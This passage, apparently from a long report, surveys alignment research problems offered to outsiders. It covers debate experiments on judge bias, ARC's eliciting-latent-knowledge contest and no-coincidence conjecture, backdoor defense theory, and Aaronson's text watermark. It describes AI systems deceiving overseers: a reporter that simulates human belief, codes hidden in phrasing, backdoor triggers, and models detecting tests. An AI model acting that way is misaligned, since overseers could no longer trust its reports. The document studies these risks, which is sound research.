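Debate improved judges' accuracy in both experiments and a single adviser did not, but the size of debate's benefit is less certain. Rahman and colleagues report a 15-point advantage for debate among judges with mainstream views, but about half of it arises because the single adviser made those judges less accurate. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the judges did worse than chance before the debate. The reported percentages fit a group of 92, with 38 right before the debate and 53 after, and someone guessing 92 times could easily get 53 right.

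The single adviser is also a weak comparison, since anyone who trusts it completely will be right only half the time. Real AI systems usually give the answer they rate most likely. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a more realistic setup with 192 participants, using questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75 per cent of the time. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. These arguments helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people checked the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones. A debate that beats the single adviser might therefore still do no better than simply believing the model.

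Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, came closer to testing what a determined liar could do. They generated 68 debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of them, one side exploited a known bias by repeating an early claim to anchor the judge, padding the argument, using jargon or slipping in a logical fallacy. They registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed the verdicts of 369 people. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. None of the four tricks had a significant effect by itself.

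This probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge and put none off. In the real game, both sides could also use tricks, and the effects might partly cancel out. Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the order of speaking was fixed within each, so the difference may come from the stories.

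Some developers might prefer to avoid human weaknesses by using a weaker AI model as the judge. This gave mixed results in Carro and colleagues' tests. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop that was not statistically significant.

### Systematic human error

In August 2025 Irving, by then chief scientist at UK AISI, posted the institute's list of problems in cognitive science as part of the Alignment Project, a research fund. The list restates the 2019 question without tying it to debate. An AI model produces outputs whose quality is knowable in principle. People who know less than the model rate them, perhaps with help from weaker AI systems, and developers train the model on the ratings. The problem is how to collect the ratings so that systematic error stays out of the model.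 Raters' random mistakes mostly average out, but if all the raters prefer long answers, the model learns to write long answers.

One subproblem is whether giving more weight to the judgements that raters are confident about would improve alignment. A psychologist cannot easily measure alignment, but she can measure accuracy on questions with known answers instead, which makes the problem well-posed. Carro and colleagues have already run a version of this test by pooling their judges' verdicts. Group accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 after it with equal votes, and from 45.8 to 65.3 with votes weighted by confidence. The percentages fit 72 group decisions, so weighting gained a net two correct decisions. Another question on the list is whether discussion helps. In the same study it did not, as accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the judges talked and 62.2 after.

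Another subproblem concerns cross-examination, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2020 as a remedy for debaters winning through ambiguity. A debater can shift the meaning of an early statement once it sees where the argument is going. If the debater is an AI, the judge can question a copy saved when the statement was made, which has no access to the later argument. UK AISI asks researchers to reproduce the benefit with human debaters. This is well-posed as a replication because an effect either appears or doesn't, but a person can't be copied, so the experimenter must first invent a substitute for the saved copy. Another task is to test prover-estimator debate, a newer version of the game, on human participants.

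These subproblems are easier to start on than the 2019 question, and a referee could judge most of the answers. They still leave open how good human judges need to be. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a forum post from UK AISI, proposes a measure for this, ε, which is the largest share of questions that human judges get wrong, without anyone knowing which ones. The post sketches a debate in which the side attacking a claim may overrule the human judge on up to that share of questions. A claim survives only if its support doesn't depend on the overruled answers. A psychologist would estimate ε, and a theorist would design a game that is safe at that value.

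It is hard to decide which questions to count. Suppose people are wrong about 1 per cent of the questions they ordinarily meet. Debaters who train to win might learn to steer every argument into that 1 per cent, and the judge would then be wrong nearly all the time. A commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε on questions that have no known answer. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and more time can sometimes supply a better answer for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the method stops being useful and then lower it a little, which would mean choosing ε to keep the method useful rather than to make it safe.

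### Who took up the work

In OpenAI's announcement of the 2019 paper, Irving and Askell wrote that the company was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists. They were also meeting regularly with a group connected to Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences. There seems to be no public count of how many people answered the call. Later experimenters cited it, and Liu and colleagues present their study as building on it.

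Most of these experimenters appear to come from computing. On Recchia and colleagues' seven-person team, two list a computer science department and the others work at small research firms. Two of the seventeen people on Carro and colleagues' team list a neuroscience institute or laboratory. Affiliations are a rough guide, since they often name a university without a department, and some of these people may have trained in psychology. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues still found little empirical work on cognitive biases in scalable oversight, the study of how people can judge AI outputs beyond their own ability.

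Irving has since repeated the call, this time with cognitive scientists as co-authors. He probably would not have needed to repeat it if enough psychologists had responded the first time. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, describes the judgements that alignment training depends on as "strikingly under-examined". It names five bottlenecks, including limited attention and the difficulty of checking work that requires more expertise than the judge has.

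It is also unclear whether the findings have changed how any company trains its models. Liu and colleagues told their debaters which tricks to use and did not study whether debaters would learn such tricks through training. Carro and colleagues cite a training experiment in which debaters learned to exploit a weaker language model that judged them. Whether debaters would also learn to exploit human judges is close to the question Irving and Askell asked in 2019, and experiments with human debaters could never fully answer it.

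## The Alignment Research Center's prizes and formal conjectures

A careful judge can resist a persuasive liar only if some of the evidence she sees is sound. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the first paper on debate. ARC started from a case in which all the evidence might be false. Its problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), is to train an AI model to answer straightforward questions honestly whenever the answer is unambiguous and the model knows it.

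### The vault and the reporter

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives a plain account of ARC's example, an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI operates sensors, levers and traps that its owners don't understand, so they judge it by the camera and reward it if they see the diamond after an attempted theft. If a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, the owners see a diamond and reward whatever the AI did. Training may then push the AI towards letting thieves tape up photographs, because this earns as much reward as stopping them. A better camera would help in a real vault, but ARC assumes that the owners can never be sure of any sensor.

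They could still ask the AI. Its predictor, the part that forecasts what the camera will show, may have inferred that a photograph covers the lens. ARC considers attaching another network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on videos where they believe they know the answer.

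This training could produce two very different reporters. A "direct translator" reports the predictor's conclusions in human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. The two give the same answers on every video that people label correctly, so correct labels cannot separate them. They differ when someone has covered the lens, but people would label such a video wrongly, and those labels would favour the human simulator.

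### A game of proposals and counterexamples

ARC turned this into an entry problem by treating it as a game. An entrant proposes a way to train the reporter, and ARC tries to describe a situation in which that training would produce a human simulator. The situation can be far-fetched but must be consistent.

One natural proposal is to penalise complicated reporters. The predictor has already located the diamond, so translating its conclusion ought to be simpler than simulating a human mind. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that represents the world as individual atoms. A translator would have to look up the atoms one by one and recognise the diamond from their pattern, which could be more complicated than simulating a person.

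Another proposal was to test the reporter by swapping in a predictor that works in a completely different way. An honest reporter should stop giving sensible answers, while a human simulator would carry on as before, much as a fake translator of Chinese might also "translate" a recording in Klingon. ARC answered that a dishonest reporter could first check whether it was connected to the usual predictor, and give nonsense answers if it wasn't.

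*Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), lists nine features of the situations that had defeated every approach so far. For example, the tampering may be so thorough that nothing the owners do later would reveal it. A proposal that handled the whole list, so that ARC would need something new to break it, was worth $5,000. A proposal that ARC had not considered, and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break, could win $50,000.

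Debate does not rule out the human simulator, because the human ARC imagines already has all the help that AI assistants can give her within a limited computing budget, and the simulator imitates her with that help.

ARC meant the contest to teach people how it thinks as well as to collect ideas. Entrants could send in a rough outline and hear whether it was likely to qualify, and ARC invited "dumb" questions. One entrant posted two sketches under *Prizes for ELK proposals* so that ARC could explain in public why existing counterexamples applied to them.

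People could work on the problem with little preparation. Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker who sat on ARC's board, had never written his own machine learning code or read a textbook on the subject. He estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on the problem, and ARC judged his proposals worth $15,000, though as a board member he could not accept the money. Another reader spent about five hours on ARC's report and one more writing a proposal and a counterexample to it.

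### What the contest produced

ARC first judged 30 early proposals from 25 people, and its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* puts the payout at $70,000. The contest had drawn 197 proposals by the time it closed in February 2022. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody received $50,000. For comparison, the AI Alignment Prize of 2017–2019 drew 99 entries over four rounds, according to LessWrong, with only ten in the last round.

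The organisers were pleased with the number and quality of the entries, but the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that most entries explored approaches ARC had already considered.

Sam Marks won $20,000 in the first round. He argued that an honest reporter's answers should not jump when the world has barely changed, and proposed penalising reporters whose answers do. Suppose a robber steals the diamond while raising a screen that shows the camera a film of the diamond still in place. He does this ten times, taking one second to raise the screen the first time and half as long each time after. The tenth time takes about two thousandths of a second, which fits between two frames of the video. A direct translator gives much the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, but a human simulator reports a theft nine times and then says that the diamond is safe.

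ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence hardly changes the stored text but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would change sharply.

More than half of the winning entries that ARC listed share another idea, rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. The truth about the vault should be more useful for this than a mistaken belief. But a reporter could hide a code in its phrasing, or in its answers to questions that people can't check. Entries that this trick defeated received an honourable mention. Others restricted the wording and required the answers to be consistent with one another. To defeat those, ARC had to assume that a reporter could hide its code inside a coherent false story, for instance in details that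 no camera records. ARC counted this as a new assumption and paid the prize.

Other winning entries met the counterexamples below.

| Training strategy | Why it might favour honesty | ARC's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Let the reporter read only a small part of the predictor's state | A human simulator needs the camera footage, and an honest reporter can look elsewhere | It sometimes takes less information to work out what people will believe than what is true |
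| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | The compression throws away details that a human simulator needs | The most compact summary may be a description of what people would believe |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | Honesty is easy with the weakest predictor, and each step requires only a small change | A predictor may add a new way of modelling the world, and simulating a person may be easier than translating it |
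| Alter the predictor's state until one answer changes, then check that the other answers still fit | A false account should fall apart when somebody interferes with its causes | The reporter can watch for the interference and make up a story to match |

None of the entries solved ELK by ARC's standard, since ARC could describe a failure for each family of proposals.

### Judging by counterexample

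Outsiders could easily enter the game but had trouble checking its results. A neutral third party could see whether a strategy dealt with the nine listed features, but could not so easily judge whether a new counterexample was fair or added enough to earn a prize. ARC had warned that the rules "aren't fully precise", and it later admitted making many "fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It was also unsure whether its own counterexample to the compression strategy was computationally possible.

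Astral Codex Ten warned readers that many of ARC's objections would seem "speculative or nitpicky or bizarre", and noted that ARC admitted this. ARC defended them by arguing that a superintelligent system would have options people cannot imagine, and that one failure might be fatal. If nobody can prove a strategy safe, developers can at least choose one that fails only under many pessimistic assumptions at once.

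This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but a poor way to decide that the problem is solved. If a strategy survives, this shows only that a small group of people could not think of a way to break it in a limited time. The game also provides little evidence about how likely any of the failures are in the models that companies actually train, as ARC acknowledged when it announced the contest.

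ARC published the winners' names but not their occupations. Some were already in the field. Abram Demski had come to MIRI through its 2013 workshops, and Beth Barnes and Christiano had proposed cross-examination for debate in 2020. Jacob Hilton, who won $10,000 in the first round and shared another $5,000, worked at OpenAI at the time. He later joined ARC and by 2026 was helping to organise its next big contest. Marks was studying for a doctorate in mathematics and later did safety research at the AI company Anthropic, a path similar to those of the able young researchers MIRI found at its workshops. Established professors who changed fields because of ELK are harder to find.

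### Arguments that fall short of proof

Later in 2022, ARC released *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, a paper on heuristic arguments, which make a mathematical claim plausible without proving it. ARC described the paper's problem as central to its approach to ELK.

Heuristic arguments usually treat quantities as independent until someone points out a connection. Suppose two parts of a neural network each output 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest. With no other information, the natural estimate is that both output 1 at the same time on a quarter of the inputs. If someone then notices that both parts copy the same input bit, the estimate rises to a half. Unlike the conclusion of a valid proof, a heuristic estimate can change with each new observation. ARC wanted rules strict enough for a computer to check such arguments.

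In the vault, the predictor may forecast a picture of the diamond either because the diamond will be there or because a photograph will be over the lens. The 2022 paper expressed the hope that heuristic arguments could separate cases in which "similar behaviors are produced by very different mechanisms", in a passage quoted in the prediction-market question *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?* Instead of training a reporter to be honest, developers would find an explanation for forecasts they trust, then check whether it also accounts for a new forecast.

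In 2023, ARC offered $5,000 for an answer to either of two questions from this research about matrix completion. Suppose someone has measured how strongly some pairs of quantities vary together, but not others. The measured values limit what the missing ones can be. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. One of ARC's questions was how fast a computer can decide whether the missing values can be filled in consistently. Either a fast algorithm or a proof, under a standard assumption, that none exists would have won the prize.

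A computer scientist could work on this question without having heard of alignment, and another could review the answer. ARC received no complete solution and paid smaller sums for partial results. The case for the question's relevance to alignment was weak, because it depended on ARC's methods for estimating how the parts of a network vary together. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), ARC called its earlier prizes "more pedagogical or less central to our agenda".

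### An outrageous coincidence

A heuristic argument can explain a surprising fact only if the fact has an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always happen for a reason. If 3s made up 11 per cent of the digits of π rather than 10, he would expect there to be an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

Eric Neyman turned this principle into a precise conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). He had joined ARC after a doctorate in theoretical computer science at Columbia University, so he knew what a complexity theorist would accept as a well-posed problem.

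The conjecture concerns circuits, which are networks of simple operations, or gates, on bits. A circuit is reversible if each gate is one-to-one, so that no two inputs to the circuit give the same output. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there exists an algorithm V, running in polynomial time, which receives C and a string of advice s and satisfies two conditions:

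1. For every C that has property P, there is an s, of length polynomial in the size of C, such that V(C, s) = 1.
2. For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, no such s exists.

Neyman suggests building a random circuit from n² layers. Each layer randomly divides the 3n wires into groups of three and applies to each group a random one-to-one operation on three bits, chosen from the 8! = 40,320 possible.

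Property P looks like an outrageous coincidence if we treat a random circuit as a random reshuffling of all 3n-bit strings.

1. An input that ends in n zeros has 2n bits left to choose, so there are 2²ⁿ such inputs.
2. The output for each one also ends in n zeros with probability 1/2ⁿ. Call this a hit.
3. The expected number of hits is 2²ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ = 2ⁿ.
4. The chance of no hits at all is about (1 − 1/2ⁿ) multiplied by itself 2²ⁿ times, which is close to e to the power −2ⁿ.

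For n = 10 the circuit has 30 wires. 1,048,576 inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a hit, so about 1,024 hits are expected. The chance of no hits is roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

Some circuits have the property anyway. If C flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones, so there are never any hits. The circuit's structure explains why, and a short piece of advice could describe that structure. Neyman conjectures that every circuit with property P has some such structure, that V can check a short description of it, and that nearly all random circuits lack any such structure.

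V may accept some circuits that lack property P. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n thoroughly. Those 2n bits can end in n zeros in 2ⁿ ways, and each has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of still ending in n zeros after scrambling. The expected number that do is therefore about one, and the chance that none do is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. Many circuits of this type will have property P and many will not, with no visible difference between them. V has to accept all those that have it, so showing that the first n bits don't change should be enough to make V accept. The conjecture allows this because such circuits are very rare among random ones.

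ARC considered two earlier versions of this statement. The first used circuits with one output bit and the property that the output is always 1. But most deep random circuits of this kind give the same output on every input, so the property is not surprising. V could also succeed without any advice by trying a few random inputs. The second version used circuits that turn 2n bits into n bits, and the property that they never output all zeros. Trying random inputs no longer worked, but the property was still not surprising, a problem that reversible circuits appear to remove.

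### Whether anyone could settle it

One hit is enough to show that a circuit lacks property P, and anyone can check it. Showing that a circuit has the property seems to require going through all 2²ⁿ inputs. NP = coNP is the claim that statements of this second kind always have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Most complexity theorists believe it is false. If the 99 per cent in the conjecture were 100 per cent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP.

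The link comes from a short construction. Take any circuit D that reads n bits and returns one bit. Build a reversible circuit that reads three strings x, y and z of n bits each, and returns them unchanged if D(x) = 1. If D(x) = 0, it flips every bit of z. When z is all zeros, the output ends in zeros exactly if D(x) = 1. So the new circuit has property P if and only if D never returns 1, and deciding that is a standard hard problem. (ARC's footnote has this the wrong way round, apparently by a slip.)

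The conjecture is weaker than NP = coNP because V may be wrong about a few random circuits. If NP equalled coNP, a perfect V would exist and the conjecture would be true. A disproof would therefore show that NP ≠ coNP, which would imply P ≠ NP and settle the most famous open problem in computer science.

A proof may be no easier to find. Neyman suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. UK AISI nevertheless lists proving it as a problem for complexity theorists. Neyman thinks the realistic goal is to find a particular V that probably works, even if nobody can ever prove it. This brings back some of the old difficulty, since referees would have to judge whether V probably works instead of checking a proof.

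The conjecture still appears to be open, with no published proof or disproof by people or AI. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) comes closest to the networks that ARC cares about. It studies neural networks with random weights instead of reversible circuits.

In the LessWrong post *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, glauberdebona argued that the conjecture would imply a stronger version of itself under a plausible extra assumption. In the stronger version, V could correctly reject any share, short of all, of the random circuits that lack property P, though its running time might rise steeply as the share grew. Glauberdebona took this as a reason for some doubt and leaned towards thinking the conjecture false. Hilton replied that the stronger version seemed plausible to him too, so the result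 would not much reduce his confidence.

Hilton also said that ARC would have to give up the conjecture if more than a tiny fraction of random reversible circuits turned out to have property P, since the property would then no longer be an outrageous coincidence. Neyman reported that in some experiments with small circuits, the reason for property P was obvious at a glance. This is mild support at best, since small circuits have little room for obscure reasons. In *refuting NCP*, the sceptic awestover expects the principle to hold for many "squishy" systems, roughly those that compress well, but not in general. If trained networks are squishy in this sense, ARC's research could remain viable even if its conjecture is false.

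### Defending against a hidden trigger

ARC's work on backdoors led to another formal question. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on one particular input, the trigger. UK AISI includes the problem in its list because an AI system might behave well throughout testing and then do harm under conditions that arise only after release.

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and others, 2024) treats this as a contest between an attacker, who plants the backdoor, and a defender, who has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. A class of functions is "defendable" if the defender can usually do so, and "learnable" (short for probably approximately correct learnable) if an algorithm can, with high probability, work out any function in the class nearly perfectly from random examples.

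If a class is learnable, it is also defendable. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect model, which is safe because random inputs almost never include the trigger. She learns a clean copy of the model from these examples. She then treats a new input as suspicious if the copy and the model disagree on it.

This does not help with a large AI model, because anyone who could relearn it so easily would hardly need the original. The open question is whether there is a natural class of functions that people can defend efficiently but cannot learn efficiently. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* calls this a central theoretical challenge. A good example would show that a defender can recognise a trigger without relearning the model. A computer scientist can start on this question immediately, and a referee could easily judge an answer, except for whether the class is "natural",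 meaning not invented for the purpose.

The link to safety depends on how the trigger is chosen. The paper's attacker must make the backdoor work for a randomly chosen trigger. A model that behaved well until it had a chance to misbehave would have selected its own trigger, so a defence against random triggers might not catch it.

### A contest with a score

According to the summary *competing with sampling*, ARC has worked since 2025 towards the more concrete goal of estimating properties of a network's outputs better than one can by running it on random inputs. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion. Testing a million random inputs would probably miss it, and a very capable system might also detect that it is being tested. ARC hopes that a method that reads the network's weights could estimate the danger without having to observe the failure.

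Its 2026 contest, the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, requires a much simpler estimate. Entrants are given an untrained network with random weights, which they can inspect, and must estimate the average value of each output over random inputs within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations.

For a single neuron, calculating the average output from the weights is clearly more accurate than sampling. A common type of neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input follows the standard bell curve, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging the outputs for 10,000 random inputs typically gives an error of about 0.006. In a deep network, the inputs to later neurons no longer follow a bell curve and depend on one another in complicated ways. ARC's methods beat sampling when a network is wide but break down as it gets deeper.

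A grader ranks the entries by their average error, with some credit for staying under the budget, and re-runs the final ones on networks that nobody has seen. The problem is about as well-posed as possible. ARC did not have to judge essays, as it had with the 197 submitted to its earlier contest, and it encouraged entrants to use AI models freely. An entrant recalled that one of the AI systems he used had found no significant improvement by itself.

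Writing rules to prevent cheating became the hard part. The organisers warned at the start that entrants could cheat the program that counts operations, for example by altering the counts in its memory. AIcrowd runs the contest for ARC, and its *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* lists what it has since banned, including any calculation that the counter cannot detect.

ARC strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling entirely, but the best entries in the first phase tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, ARC made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to give other methods a better chance. This is reasonable for a sponsor that wants to develop a certain kind of method, but it makes a win in the second phase weaker evidence that reading the weights generally beats running the network. Submissions close on 17 October 2026,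 and the two phases carry $150,000 in prizes.

### From the conjecture back to the vault

Even if someone proved the no-coincidence conjecture, several further steps would have to hold before the vault's owners were any safer.

The result would have to extend from circuits to trained networks. Property P is an exact claim about every input of a certain form, while a trained network is surprising because it does well on average. ARC believes, on intuition, that both surprises have explanations for the same underlying reason. A proof about reversible circuits would support this belief but not establish it.

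Developers would also have to find the explanation. If the conjecture is true, a short piece of advice exists for each special circuit, but there may be no fast way to find it. ARC hopes to build up the explanation of a network step by step as training changes the network's initially random weights. The White-Box Estimation Challenge concerns the starting point, and ARC admits that even this is incomplete.

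The explanation would then have to serve the reporter's purpose. ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read it, and plans to use it for automatic checks, such as flagging a forecast that shows the diamond but was produced in an unfamiliar way. The cause may be harmless, though. If the owners move the vault's lights, the predictor may produce the same picture in a new way. Someone would still have to decide which flags indicate theft, and the cameras can't settle that.

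So the formal statement lost much of what made ELK relevant, but it gave researchers something specific to dispute. Before, they had told ARC whether they shared its intuition about explanations, and could say little more. Now a sceptic can try to construct circuits that have property P for no visible reason, which requires no opinion about AI. Neyman wrote that a disproof might make ARC lose faith that neural networks are explainable and turn to other research. Few of the problems that alignment researchers have offered to outsiders specify a result that would change the sponsor's mind.

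A positive answer would be harder to interpret, because the conjecture doesn't require V to look at a circuit's structure. An outsider who found a V that succeeded by a clever form of sampling would have a publishable result in complexity theory, but ARC would learn nothing about neural networks and would want to revise the conjecture and start again. Neyman thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than to be false for an unsatisfying reason.

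## Scott Aaronson's search for a problem at OpenAI

Scott Aaronson, now at the University of Texas at Austin, has spent most of his career proving what quantum computers can and cannot do. In June 2022 he took leave to work on alignment at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, was already working on alignment and had been Aaronson's student at MIT, where his course project grew into a joint paper on quantum money. In his post *OpenAI!* (2022), Aaronson asked what complexity theory could contribute to getting an AI to do what people want, and wrote, "Yeah, I don't know the answer either."

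Scott Aaronson's move to OpenAI began as a joke on his blog. Readers asked what it would take for him to work on alignment, and he replied that he would need a technical question, even a small one, that somebody could potentially answer and on which he had an unusual angle. He added that he had a terrible record with topics he worked on only because he felt he should. Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious.

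Aaronson told Daniel Filan, in an early 2023 interview for the podcast AXRP, that he had been sceptical. He had studied AI for a year or two as a graduate student, around 2000, and thought many people knew far more about it. But OpenAI let him work from Texas, keep 30 per cent of his time for his quantum research group, and stop teaching for the year. Few outside experts get such an offer. Some people suspected that OpenAI mainly wanted his name, and he admitted that he couldn't prove otherwise.

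### The analogy with interactive proofs

OpenAI's case to Aaronson rested on interactive proofs, the part of complexity theory that also inspired debate. The theorem IP = PSPACE implies that a weak verifier can learn the right answer to any question in PSPACE by cleverly questioning an all-powerful prover that may be lying. Aaronson's example was an alien who claims that White can always win at chess. Nobody on Earth could check this by playing out every game, but the alien could convince a doubter in a short conversation that required the doubter to do only small calculations. If the claim were false, the alien could not reliably convince the doubter.

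OpenAI hoped to use interactive proofs with a person as the verifier and an AI as the prover, but Aaronson never got this beyond an analogy. The proof of the IP = PSPACE theorem takes a claim written as a logical formula and turns it into a polynomial by replacing its ANDs and ORs with arithmetic. A prover who lies about a polynomial will be wrong at nearly every point the verifier might test. "White wins at chess" can be written as such a formula, but nobody knows how to write "this AI will be nice to people" as one.

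Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped Aaronson would find a mathematical definition of goodness. In their weekly calls, Aaronson reported on his smaller projects, and Sutskever encouraged him and then asked for the definition. Aaronson said he would keep thinking about it.

Interpretability had the opposite problem. Researchers got results by trying things out, but they had no theorem to explain why a method should work. Aaronson thought hundreds of engineers at OpenAI could do this kind of work better than he could.

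He also read drafts of ARC's papers on eliciting latent knowledge and heuristic arguments, and liked them as an aspiration. He would have enjoyed the question of how to formalise heuristic arguments even if it had nothing to do with AI, but he found its connection to alignment weaker than Christiano did. One difficulty is that a good explanation depends on who is asking. A pebble's fall can be explained by the curvature of space-time, by the Earth being near, or by somebody letting go of it. But a mathematician of the 1700s would have thought it hopeless to define "proof", and logicians later defined it.

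### Data or a theory

Aaronson had known the alignment community since about 2006 but kept his distance. He explained why in November 2022, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He argued that a science needs either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory to make progress, because something outside the researchers has to show them when they have gone wrong. Quantum computing had a clear theory for decades before it had interesting experiments, while deep learning has enormous amounts of data and almost no theory. He thought alignment had neither, and that such a field risks becoming like a cult whose leaders decide which problems are important.

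Any logician could check that MIRI's theorem about FairBot was true, but nothing outside the institute could show that it was the right theorem for AI. Aaronson thought systems such as GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E had changed the situation, because researchers could now try a safety measure on them and see whether it worked. His slides, *Reform AI Alignment* (Aaronson, 2023), sum up his advice as starting wherever one can make progress.

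The name came from Aaronson's blog post of the previous November, *Reform AI Alignment*, which used the names of two branches of Judaism to contrast an "Orthodox" camp around Yudkowsky and MIRI with a "Reform" camp. The Reform camp included Aaronson and, he believed, a large share of the safety researchers in universities and companies. It studies existing systems because they are one of the few sources of feedback, and it worries at least as much about bad people using powerful AI as about an AI with aims of its own. It expects a disaster that people see coming for decades and fail to prevent, and it wants the public and mainstream scientists involved. In the comments, Aaronson put the chance of human extinction within a century at one in six or more.

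In the LessWrong thread *Scott Aaronson on Reform AI Alignment*, one reader called the labels harmful and good only for "tribal warfare". The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied under Aaronson's post. He agreed that it is hard to get feedback from reality, and said this was why the Orthodox camp was pessimistic. He asked how DALL-E's failures could show anyone how to align an agent that might be deceiving its testers. On this view, Aaronson's rule favors problems that people can measure now, whether or not they matter. Aaronson answered that researchers had already learned relevant things from current models. For example, when a model has learned to give false answers, they can sometimes find the true answers represented inside it.

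Aaronson expected AI that could destroy the world with the help of bad people to arrive decades before AI that could do so alone. Kokotajlo guessed that the gap would be about a year, with a 5 per cent chance that people would use AI to destroy the world in that time. Work against misuse is urgent if Aaronson is right, but it addresses a much smaller part of the danger under Kokotajlo's guess.

Aaronson also expected deception to develop gradually, so that models would deceive clumsily before they could do it well. His example was a GPT model that had to write a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently. The model named the secret condition "not five". He conceded to Filan that the problem sounded impossible if skilled deception arrived all at once, and he called the gradual case both more plausible and more productive to work on. Being more productive to work on is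 a good reason to study the gradual case, but it isn't evidence that deception will develop that way.

### How the watermark works

Aaronson wanted a project that OpenAI could deploy in a real system, that addressed a real safety worry, and that could draw on theoretical computer science. He had feared that no project would meet all three conditions. In the summer of 2022, trolls on his blog were impersonating people convincingly, and he realised that GPT would make this much easier. Most of the misuses he could think of, such as cheating on essays, mass propaganda and framing someone by imitating their writing style, depend on hiding that a machine wrote the text, so he set out to make that harder.

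OpenAI could store everything its models write and search the records, but the results might reveal what other users had been doing. It could train a classifier to recognise machine-written text, but some classifiers have labelled parts of the Bible as machine-written, and such tools should become less accurate as models write more like people.

Aaronson chose to hide a signal in the text itself. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's scheme keeps the probabilities but changes how the server picks.

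1. A pseudorandom function is a calculation whose results look random to anyone who lacks a secret key. For each candidate token, the server feeds it the previous four tokens and the candidate, and gets a number r between 0 and 1.
2. The server chooses the candidate with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the candidate's probability.
3. To test a text later, the key holder recalculates r for each token in it and adds up ln(1/(1 − r)).

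Suppose a sentence begins "The weather was" and the model is considering three words.

| Candidate | p | r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| cold | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| odd | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.17 |

The server writes "cold", which will later add ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3, to the total.

An unlikely word has a large exponent, so it is chosen only if its r is close to 1. The exponent 1/p gives each candidate exactly probability p of being chosen, as in an ordinary random choice. For any x between 0 and 1, a candidate's r^(1/p) is below x when its r is below x^p. This happens with probability x^p, so the density of r^(1/p) at x is p·x^(p−1). The other candidates' probabilities add up to 1 − p, so the chance that their values of r^(1/p) are all below x is x^(1−p). Multiplying the density by this chance gives p for every x, and integrating from 0 to 1 gives a total probability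 of p.

To anyone without the key, a single answer therefore looks like an unmarked one and is no worse in quality. A small drawback is that the same prompt always produces the same text. Aaronson suggested mixing in some true randomness to address this, though that weakens the watermark.

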